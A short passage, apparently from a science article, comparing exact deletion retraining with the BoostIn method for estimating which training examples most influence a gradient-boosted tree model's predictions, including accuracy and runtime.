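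The study also tested exact deletion, which retrains the model without each example in turn. This found the single most influential example for a prediction, but it did poorly across the researchers' five tests. On average, removing the two examples it ranked highest changed the test loss less than removing only the top one. Deleting a single example can change the trees' splits, and the effects of these changes are not additive across examples. BoostIn keeps the splits fixed, which made it worse at predicting the effect of one deletion but better at selecting a group. It also took about a second or less to score a training set against one test example, while retraining took up to an hour and a half.
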